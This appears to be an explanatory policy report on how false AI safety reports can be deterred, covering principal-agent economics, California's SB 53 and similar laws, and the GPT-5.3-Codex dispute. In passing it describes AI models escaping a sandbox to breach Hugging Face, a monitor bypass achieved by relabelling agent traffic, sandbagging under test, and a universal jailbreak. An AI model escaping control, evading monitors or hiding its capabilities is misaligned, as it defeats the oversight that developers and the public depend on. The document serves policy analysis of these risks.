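# Deterring False AI Safety Reports When Oversight Is Imperfect or Captured

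## Who reports on AI safety, and to whom

Companies that build advanced AI models, and the people who check those companies, report to governments and the public on how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. A safety report may contain a test score, a risk rating or an account of an accident. Most of what the public knows about these risks comes from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which earn money from the models they judge safe. Lawmakers have begun to set penalties for false reports, and how well these penalties work is as much an economic question as a legal one.

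The simplest version of the system has four parties. A developer is a company that builds an AI model and gains if others judge the model safe enough to release. An evaluator is a person or body that tests the model, or audits the developer, and reports the result. A regulator, a government body with some authority over the developer, receives the results. The public cannot run the tests and relies on the regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed system in which developers would report risks, incidents and safeguards to governments, other developers and independent experts, but would tell only governments how they train and deploy their models.

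An evaluation is first-party when the developer's own staff run the tests, second-party when the developer hires a contractor, and third-party when the testers have no commercial or contractual ties to the developer. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction and values third parties for their independence, large numbers and diversity. Few of the evaluators that companies now describe as independent fit the third-party definition neatly. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, takes no payment for its risk assessments, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that developers have given it access to models and tokens (units of model use). An evaluator in this position could lose that access. METR lists its assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic models as partnerships, and those of the Chinese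 models DeepSeek and Qwen as having no company involvement.

### Following one test result

The most common test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions that a computer marks. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the model cards that developers publish with their models and found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological-risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. For the other tests, Epoch AI found too little information to tell what the measured performance corresponded to, so a reader can have the true result and still not know what it means.

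The developer then compares the score with a threshold, which it usually wrote itself and can rewrite. Anthropic rewrote one between its February and August 2026 risk reports. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company's trigger for novel weapons used to cover AI that can "significantly help" threat actors and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In the August report, Anthropic grants that its models may give such actors significant help, and concludes that they fall below the new threshold. The new wording is public, so the change is not deceptive, but someone who hears only "below the threshold" learns much less than someone who sees the score.

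An outside evaluator may check the developer's work. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of that August report. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of evaluator. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish, so it would need that approval even to tell the public that the risk rating was too low. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of the previous report, and Anthropic has said it will consider wider rights after this one. METR, in the highest tier, can publish without approval, though Anthropic can still require narrow redactions. METR may dispute those redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

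Developers sometimes release a different system from the one the evaluator tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that most evaluators can only send a model questions and read its answers, and that companies frequently update their systems without inviting evaluators back. In an April 2026 cybersecurity case, the UK government's AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a general way around the safeguards, in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI reported that it had fixed the problem and that outside testers working for it had confirmed the fix. The institute could not properly test the final configuration, and Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that this left everyone else relying on OpenAI's word.

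Evaluators can also soften their own drafts, even without being threatened. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated over three visits to OpenAI, and received a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information from their report. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* adds that the evaluators changed structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's feedback, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said that their judgement calls were shaped by a worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting evaluators in after the next serious incident.

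Newer agreements handle some of this better. In November 2026 OpenAI signed terms with four assessors. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI in many cases approves the members of the research teams and chooses which staff they may question. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) records that Apollo, one of the four, secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. This lets readers know that results may be missing, though it doesn't supply them.

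The government is the last to receive results, and it can keep them from the public permanently. The United States has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told the center to pause its public reports on AI models. Two months later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the government would show its new framework for evaluating advanced models only to participating companies. The government does act on what it learns. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market until the company had strengthened their security. The public could see that decision but had little means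 of judging the evidence behind it.

There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A full account of how a model helps with a pathogen would be dangerous, and companies have trade secrets. When METR published a study of how fast Anthropic's research is speeding up, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. That may well be right, but outsiders cannot tell whether a redaction was made for safety or for convenience.

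### The principal-agent model

Economists analyse arrangements like this with the principal-agent model, in which an agent acts or reports on behalf of a principal and knows things the principal does not. Here the agents are developers and evaluators, not AI agents, and their principal is the regulator. The regulator is also an agent of the public.

The model requires the two sides to want different things. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) notes that an organisation evaluating the safety of its own product has a commercial incentive to deploy it. Outside evaluators have a weaker form of the same conflict. Charnock, Williams and colleagues warn in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that evaluators may tone down findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff.

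Conflicting interests would do little harm if the principal could see everything. But it cannot see what the tests showed, which economists call hidden information, or how hard anyone looked, which they call hidden effort. The two need different remedies, because a report can be truthful even if the search behind it was lazy. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the monitoring system that Anthropic uses to watch its internal AI agents. Charnock and colleagues describe one of the flaws this exposed. The monitors covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so changing a single setting relabelled an agent's activity and let it bypass the monitors entirely. A less persistent evaluator could have truthfully reported finding no such gap.

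*The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models a general case in which a principal asks a better-informed agent for a report and uses it to decide whether to let the agent act. The agent benefits both from the report's accuracy, which is scored once the outcome is known, and from any approval the report secures. To separate agents worth approving from the rest, the principal needs an approval rule that is nonlinear in the report, such as a pass mark. Any such rule makes the agent better off shading its report away from what it believes. The distortion is predictable, however, and in the model the principal can set the threshold to screen agents as well as if they had reported truthfully. This result applies only partly to AI safety, because the principal in the model eventually observes an outcome and can score the report against it, whereas a dangerous ability that nobody exploits may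 produce no outcome at all.

The usual answers to a principal-agent problem, as *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes, are monitoring and a change of incentives through reward or punishment. Four quantities capture the punishment side. G is the gain, what the reporter gets from a misreport that is believed. F is the penalty, what the reporter loses if someone detects the misreport and the regulator punishes it. The detection probability, q, is the chance that someone finds the misreport and can prove it. The enforcement probability, e, is the chance that the regulator then imposes the penalty; for an honest regulator e = 1. A reporter who weighs only costs and benefits will stay honest if

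q × e × F > G.

The expected penalty for a false safety report is the chance of detection, times the share of proven cases the regulator punishes, times the fine. Suppose that hiding a bad test result lets a developer release a model three months early, which is worth $50 million, and that the developer keeps this money even if it is caught. (All the numbers are invented.) If the chance of detection is one in five, the fine is $200 million, and an honest regulator punishes every proven case, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 1 × $200 million = $40 million, so lying is profitable. Raising the fine to $300 million raises the expected penalty to $60 million, which makes lying unprofitable. Now suppose the regulator punishes only half of the proven cases, perhaps because of regulatory capture, meaning industry influence that leads it to favour the industry's interests over the public's. The expected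 penalty drops to $30 million and lying is profitable again. The fine would then have to exceed $500 million to deter lying, and if the regulator never punishes, no fine is large enough.

### Five ways for a report to be wrong

A misreport is a safety report that its author knows to be false, or that misleads by leaving out material results. Many wrong reports are not misreports. Suppose a developer incorrectly announces that its model gives no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. There are at least five possible explanations.

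| Fault | What happened inside the company | Is it a misreport? |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | The model scored high and the developer published a low score, or never ran the test | Yes |
| Selective omission | The developer ran ten tests and published the eight reassuring ones | Yes, if the other two would change a reader's conclusion |
| Weak testing | Staff asked a few easy-to-refuse questions and stopped there | Only if the developer knew the test was too weak and kept quiet about it |
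| Honest error | A software fault lowered the score and nobody noticed | No |
| Optimistic judgement | The developer published a high score and argued that practical obstacles would stop an attacker | No, if it believes the argument and shows the evidence |

The detection probability q probably differs across the table. A fabricated score contradicts a log file, but an omission can be caught only by someone who knows that the missing test exists. Proving that staff knowingly used a weak test requires showing both what a good test would have looked like and what they thought at the time.

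Real cases are hard to assign to a single row. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk from chemical and biological weapons as very low. It later discovered that an internal setting had switched off its biological-weapons filters, and the logging of their alerts, on the platforms where about 50,000 contractors rated its models' answers. The gap had lasted eleven months and covered nearly 133 million exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité*, a French account of the August report, states that Anthropic rescanned the exchanges, found no clearly worrying misuse and raised its rating to "low but not negligible". By Anthropic's account, the February rating was an honest error, which it corrected in public. A reader in February could not have known whether the rating was an error or a concealment, and even now the evidence about who knew what, and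 when, comes from Anthropic.

The same August report includes a borderline case between omission and optimism. Anthropic had its own model, Claude Mythos 5, review the section on misaligned AI, with access to much of the company's internal messaging, confidential documents and source code. The model found no claim that it thought was knowingly false. It judged one passage more reassuring than the facts supported, because the passage cited a mechanism for excluding data that had repeatedly failed for a body of alignment research. This was an unusual first-party review, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it. Judgement can also err towards caution. When Anthropic released an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, it adopted stricter protections against weapons-related misuse as a precaution, after the model's performance on evaluations had improved.

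Reports can also be wrong through no human fault, because AI models sometimes behave differently under test, for instance by performing below their real ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Charnock and colleagues cite an Anthropic model, "Hacker-Opus", whose severe misalignment the company's automated evaluations missed, although the model readily joined a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure in other ways too, even for honest evaluators. A developer that publishes a sandbagged score in good faith has made an honest error, while one that saw signs of sandbagging and left them out has misreported. In both cases the model's behaviour lowers q by making the truth harder to establish, but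 a penalty can only deter the people and organisations that write the report.

F is the only one of the four quantities that a legislature can change by editing a number in a statute. Does a larger F make reports more honest once developers, evaluators and inspectors have all adjusted to it? What happens if the principal is also dishonest and would rather not collect the penalty?

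## What the law treats as a false safety report

To impose a fine for a false safety report, a regulator or prosecutor normally has to establish that the developer made a statement, that it was false or misleading, that the falsehood mattered, and that nothing about the speaker's state of mind excuses it. The chance of establishing all four is part of the detection probability q, so q can be low even when the whole report is public and most experts think it is wrong.

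### The wording of California's law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, was the first law of its kind in the United States. Its reporting rules, in the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, forbid a frontier developer to make any "materially false or misleading statement" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or how it manages them. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it follows its frontier AI framework, the document that sets out how it will assess and limit such risks. Both bans exempt a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

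On its face, the ban on false statements covers interviews and blog posts as well as model cards, because it is not limited to official filings. A developer breaches the law by staying silent only where the law requires disclosure. SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results with each new frontier model. A company that left out two alarming tests could therefore break both that rule and the ban on misleading statements.

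The law covers a narrow subject. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A lie about how often a chatbot encourages self-harm falls outside this definition. The law also doesn't cover a lie about a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, however capable, because SB 53 defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them. The ban binds only developers, so the state would need some other law, such as fraud, to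 punish an evaluator who invented a reassuring result.

A rating such as "very low" is much harder to prove false than a test score, because it is a judgement. The word "misleading" helps in cases of selective omission, where every published result may be true. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtains that version can check whether a redaction hid a danger or an embarrassment.

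The section does not define "materially". In consumer and investor law, courts generally ask whether the truth would have mattered to a reasonable person making a decision. Whose decision counts is less clear here, because SB 53 gives no official the power to approve or block a release. A court might consider the decisions of customers or of the officials who receive the reports, but the statute gives little guidance.

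To qualify for the exemption, a developer must have been both sincere and reasonable. The law therefore covers more than misreports in one respect, because a sincere but careless statement can violate it. If Anthropic's account of its February 2026 risk report is right, the "very low" rating was sincere. The exemption would then depend on whether it was reasonable to publish the rating without noticing that the company's biological-weapons filters were off for its contractors. The section of the law does not specify whether the state or the developer must prove this.

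SB 53 also requires a large developer to "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and the good-faith exemption covers only statements. A developer that breaks its framework therefore violates the law even if it never made a false statement about the framework.

### Four laws compared

New York and Illinois have copied California's wording almost exactly. The same ban and exemption appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). Neither law takes effect until 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

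Under Article 101 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model for intentionally or negligently answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

| Law | Who is covered | False reporting it punishes | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their framework | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
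| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties starting in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose AI models | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information given to the Commission on request | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

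The New York figures come from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois adds a smaller penalty for a different document, the disclosure statement that large developers must keep on file with the state from 2027. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* puts the penalty for failures such as not correcting false information at up to $1,000 a day, or at most $365,000 a year. A more important difference may be the annual audit that Illinois will require from 2028. Under the engrossed text, the auditor must describe any material deviation from the law's requirements, including the duty to follow the framework, and the developer must send a redacted copy of the report to the attorney general within 30 days of receiving it. A prosecutor in Illinois would then start with a signed outside account of what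 the company did, while a prosecutor in California may have to put one together from scratch.

For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the European cap of 3% is $600 million, or 600 times California's maximum for one violation, though fines of either size may not deter anyone. Violations of the European rule are also easier to prove. Negligence is enough, and because the rule covers "incomplete" information, the Commission need not show that an omission misled anyone. But the rule covers only what a provider tells the Commission in answer to a request, so a false claim in a public model card would have to break some other duty in the Act.

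### General deception law

Regulators could punish false safety claims long before these statutes existed. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices in commerce. Under a 1983 policy statement from the commission, the federal consumer protection agency, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The test applies regardless of how much computing power went into the model or whether the danger is catastrophic.

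The penalty is weak because, for a first deceptive claim, the commission can usually obtain only an order to stop. If the company breaks that order, the commission can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation. There are exceptions, such as when the company has also broken a specific rule, but in many cases F for a first false safety claim is close to zero, apart from legal costs and bad publicity.

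State consumer laws can be harsher. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. Most of the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to users, including suicides and shootings, but one allegation is about safety reporting. The state alleges that OpenAI falsely represented that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. As support, it alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and replaced months of necessary testing with a one-week evaluation, and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The state will have to prove these allegations.

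Florida's legal test resembles the federal one, but the state can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, even the first. A violation can be wilful even if the company didn't know its conduct was deceptive, as long as it should have known. The total fine depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The maximum for a misleading advertisement would be $10,000 if the court treated it as one violation, but $10 billion if it counted a million deceived users separately.

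The weak point in the claim about testing is the word "adequate". A company can answer that a week was adequate for the model in question, and that general statements about its commitment to safety are advertising that no reasonable person would take as fact. The allegation about the week is much more precise. If OpenAI had told the public how long it would test each model, the state could compare the promised testing time with the actual time.

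Other states have not sued over the Hugging Face breach. In August 2026 Iowa led 15 states in demanding an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). The demand could still produce evidence, because any answer would be a new statement that the states can check against other records.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

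The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI published the safety report for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first that OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against a misaligned model at that level, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

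The legal question depends almost entirely on one row of a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The row covers High cybersecurity capability and lists risks in one column and safeguards in another. The safeguards include protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. The risk column describes a model that could bypass OpenAI's own controls and adds the phrase "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy means, roughly, that a model can carry out a long chain of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

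The critics read the safeguards column literally, so they think any model rated High must have the protections. OpenAI reads the two columns together and holds that the protections address a risk that arises only in highly autonomous models, so a High model without that autonomy does not need them.

Another table in the framework does not settle the matter. Its row on long-range autonomy requires a misalignment safeguards report if a model has High capability in any tracked category. Because of the row's subject, the requirement could apply only to models with long-range autonomy, which supports OpenAI, but it could also apply to every High model, which supports the Midas Project. But OpenAI had already treated earlier GPT-5 models as High in biology, so if the requirement covers every High model, OpenAI would have owed a report for those models too.

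The critics' reading seems more natural, because a reader who wants to know what OpenAI has promised will look in the column of requirements. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Still, OpenAI's reading is not absurd. An outside summary of the framework, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, lists the misalignment safeguards as a consequence of High cybersecurity capability but qualifies this with "probably".

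OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report itself, contains material for both sides. OpenAI acknowledges that the framework's wording is ambiguous and could suggest that the safeguards apply to any High model. It explains what it meant and promises to clarify this in future versions. It also concedes that its monitoring of internal use works only after the fact and would be inadequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. The main remaining question is therefore whether the framework required the safeguards, since OpenAI has come close to admitting that it lacked them.

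OpenAI's defence also depends on the model lacking long-range autonomy, but the company acknowledges that it has no robust test for this. It relied instead on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the ability was absent, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. The system card also reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found the model still making new discoveries after tens of hours of cybersecurity analysis. This suggests some long-range autonomy, but it does not show that the model could carry out an attack without direction, and there is no agreed score above which a model counts as having the ability. In court this uncertainty would probably help OpenAI, because the state would have to prove that a statement was false.

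The best candidate for the false statement is a line in the system card's introduction, where OpenAI writes that it is "activating the associated safeguards" for High capability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own later account, Gallagher contrasts this line with the concession about monitoring further on in the card. A reader who stopped at the introduction could well be misled, but the same document discloses the gap and OpenAI's reason for it. Publishing the ambiguity on the day of release is fairly good evidence of good faith, though it does not show that the interpretation was reasonable.

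Some invented numbers show how a vague framework affects the odds of winning a false-statement case. Suppose the attorney general's lawyers see a 50% chance that a judge adopts the critics' reading of the framework. If so, they see an 80% chance that the judge finds the misstatement material, and then a 40% chance that the judge rejects the good-faith exemption. The chance of winning is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 16%. A case for breaking the framework itself needs only the first step, so it has a 50% chance. With an unambiguous framework, the first step might be 95% likely, and the judge would also find it much harder to call OpenAI's reading reasonable. Even when every fact in the dispute is public, q can be low because the uncertainty is about what the company promised.

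### Why companies can keep their promises vague

SB 53 holds a developer to the safety framework it writes for itself, so a violation is easier to prove when the company has made precise promises than when it has made loose ones. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, said the law at minimum requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it as needed. OpenAI could have avoided much of the trouble by amending its framework before the release, since SB 53 requires only that a company publish and justify a material change within 30 days.

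Gallagher gives Anthropic as an example of how far this can go. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Gallagher, a critic, the compliance framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so the specific promises are in the policy, which the law does not enforce. A company may have decent reasons for keeping experimental commitments out of a legal filing. Gallagher also cites an opposing view from Dean Ball, who argues that the technology changes too quickly for legislators to write good standards into law, and that leaving the content open is a strength of SB 53.

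Numeric limits make a broken safety commitment easier to prove, but a company can still dispute whether a limit applies. In August 2025 xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK benchmark. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a programming model that scored 71.9%. The score was clearly over the limit, so xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Google's framework is less specific, promising new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%, and Google at first replied that the evaluations of the older model still applied. xAI's release came before SB 53 took effect, but in both cases a prosecutor would first have had to show that the company's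 commitment covered the release.

Vagueness also makes the state of mind harder to prove, because people under pressure can come to believe the convenient reading. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, wrote that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable judgements as a result. If a company did, its staff might sincerely believe those judgements, and the state's case would then depend entirely on showing that they were unreasonable.

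The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 reopened the dispute over a different model. OpenAI's models had reportedly operated on their own for days, which makes it much harder to deny their long-range autonomy. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), several experts said the models appeared to have reached "Critical", the framework's highest level. OpenAI had promised to halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. One route to "Critical" requires a model to find and build working exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems. Johnston thought the models met this threshold on a plain reading, but acknowledged that the wording left room for dispute, for example over whether the attack had needed deeper access to a computer's operating system. The other route, a novel attack on a hardened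 target given only a general goal, looks closer to what happened, though the parties could also dispute whether the attack was "novel" and the target "hardened". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about the threshold, and promised a technical report.

No ruling on the February accusation is publicly known. California's attorney general declined at the time to confirm or deny any investigation, so a confidential one is possible. No fine under SB 53 or Article 101 of the EU AI Act is publicly known either, though the Commission has been able to use Article 101 for only four months. New York and Illinois cannot have fined anyone under their laws, which do not take effect until January.

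## When a larger penalty deters a false report

There are no known fines under the new AI laws to study, so nobody can yet measure how well the laws deter misreports. But we can calculate how large a fine would have to be to deter them. The calculation is simplest with an honest regulator (e = 1), because then only the gain G, the penalty F and the detection probability q matter.

### The size of the fine

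The method comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time. On this view, criminals have the same motives as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain and lose. In Becker's notation, an offence brings an income Y, which the offender keeps even if convicted. The offender pays a fine f with probability p, so the expected income is Y − pf.

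Applied to a safety report, this gives the earlier condition for honesty with e = 1. A misreport brings G for certain and is worth G − qF on average, so honesty pays when

qF ≥ G.

Some penalties also take the gain away. A court might order the developer to hand over its profits, or a regulator might withdraw the model before it has earned anything. The developer then enjoys G only if nobody detects the misreport, so lying is worth (1 − q)G − qF, and honesty pays when

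q(G + F) ≥ G.

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) uses the same payoffs for a simulated trader, built on a language model, that reports to a simulated risk manager, and adds the cost of preparing each report. An AI developer that invents a result also saves the cost of the tests, so the expected penalty has to cover that saving as well as G. (The paper's printed inequality swaps the two preparation costs, but its payoffs imply this condition.) The simulation tests the condition only weakly, because the risk manager approved few bad trades at any audit rate tried.

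Suppose a misreport is worth $100 million to a developer. The table shows, for several fines, how likely detection must be to make honest reporting more profitable than misreporting.

| Fine | Detection probability needed if the developer keeps the gain | Detection probability needed if it loses the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (California's maximum for one violation) | No probability is high enough | 99% |
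| $3 million (the maximum for a repeat violation in New York and Illinois) | No probability is high enough | 97% |
| $100 million | 100% | 50% |
| $600 million (the EU maximum for a turnover of $20 billion) | 17% | 14% |

California's fine would not deter a developer that keeps its gain after being caught, even if detection were certain. If the developer lost the whole gain on detection, the fine would deter it only if detection were almost certain. With a fine of $600 million, whether the developer keeps the gain makes little difference to deterrence.

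Most real cases would fall between the two columns, because a developer usually earns something before anyone finds the misreport. If a developer loses a share s of the gain when caught, lying is not profitable when q(F + sG) ≥ G. Suppose the $100 million arrives evenly over a year and the regulator withdraws the model after three months, so that s is 75%. With a $1 million fine, the developer loses $75 million of revenue plus the fine, or $76 million. That is less than the $100 million gain, so lying would be profitable even if detection were certain.

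California's penalty could be much larger than it looks, for two reasons. The cap applies to each violation, so a court could impose the fine many times if it found many false statements. F also includes every loss that follows from detection, such as legal costs and lost customers. If the detection probability is 20% and a developer keeps its $100 million even if caught, honesty pays only if the developer expects detection to bring losses of $500 million. That would take 500 violations at the maximum fine, or one violation at that fine and $499 million of other losses. Nearly all the deterrence against a single false statement in California therefore has to come from the risk to the developer's reputation.

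G is also harder to know than F. Only the developer has a good idea of what an early release is worth, and a fine that deters one company may not deter another. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from medicine. A company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial that gives an ineffective drug a 5% chance of approval. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless expects to lose $5 million on the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company expects to make $40 million, so it runs the trial. With the same test and 20 useless drugs for every effective one, about 56% of the approved drugs would then be useless.

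The regulator in this example could restore deterrence by cutting the false approval rate to 0.5%. This calculation assumes that the regulator announces its standard first and that the company knows how good its drug is. In AI, a fine fixed in dollars deters less as models become more valuable. A fine set as a share of turnover adjusts better to this growth in value, though turnover is only a rough guide to the gain from one misreport.

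### Misreports that nobody can detect

A larger fine F can make up for a low detection probability q, but the fine needed grows quickly as q falls. If a misreport is worth $100 million and the developer keeps the gain even when caught, a 10% chance of detection requires a fine of $1 billion, and a 1% chance requires $10 billion. If q is zero, the expected penalty is zero however large the fine.

Chen (2026), in *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents*, proves this for a business that buys insurance for its AI agents. The business declares which model it uses, and the insurer charges more to cover an unreliable one. The business can therefore save money by declaring a reliable model and running a worse one. The insurer watches how often the agents fail and charges a penalty if the failures don't fit the declared model. Chen shows that the smallest penalty that deters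 every kind of business is the highest ratio, among them, of the gain from misreporting to the probability of detection. If a misreport is profitable and the insurer has no chance of detecting it, no finite penalty will deter it.

The ratio also shows which lies are hardest to deter, and these need not be the most profitable. Suppose a fabricated test score is worth $100 million to a developer and investigators would prove it half the time. A fine of $200 million is enough to deter it. Now suppose leaving out an awkward experiment is worth only $40 million, but investigators would prove it 4% of the time. Deterring that takes a fine of $1 billion. If the law sets one maximum fine for both, it has to be high enough to deter the omission, or developers will leave things out.

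Some misreports probably have a detection probability close to zero. A manager who suspects that a model could help with a pathogen can decide not to commission the test and tell no one. The report then truthfully lists every test the company ran. To prove a misreport, an investigator would have to show what the manager suspected, and the manager may never have written that down.

Vague promises also raise the necessary fine, because they lower the chance of winning a case. If that chance is 16%, as in the invented odds for the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, deterring a misreport worth $100 million to the company would take a fine of $625 million.

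Chen gives three options for a misreport that is profitable and undetectable: improve the checking, stop accepting that report, or live with the risk. A regulator could improve the checking by requiring developers to keep records of planned and abandoned tests. It might also stop accepting "very low risk" as a conclusion unless the developer supports it with tests that an outsider can repeat. A manager could then no longer profit from an untested assurance, though the regulator still would not know what the manager privately suspected.

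Chen's result assumes that the insurer wants to find misreports and collects the penalty. That is a fair assumption because an insurer loses money when a client lies, but a public regulator loses nothing directly when it misses a false safety report.

### What a company can pay

Raising a fine above what the company owns also adds no deterrence. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this limit for accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way. For the same reason, a power company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

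In the condition for honesty, F must therefore be the smaller of the fine and the company's assets. If a developer can pay at most $400 million and keeps a $100 million gain, the detection probability must be at least 25% to deter a false report, even if the statute allows a fine of $10 billion.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, criticize economists for treating wrongdoers who escape detection and wrongdoers who cannot pay as the same problem. The distinction matters for choosing a remedy because a larger fine can make up for a low chance of detection only until it reaches the limit of the company's assets. Beyond that limit, only better detection helps.

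For the largest AI developers, limited assets are probably not the main obstacle to deterrence. A company with a turnover of $20 billion can most likely pay a $600 million fine. A young company could be harder to deter, because its model may be worth billions to investors before it has much revenue. Under the EU rule its maximum fine would be €15 million, so the statutory cap would limit the penalty well before the risk of bankruptcy did.

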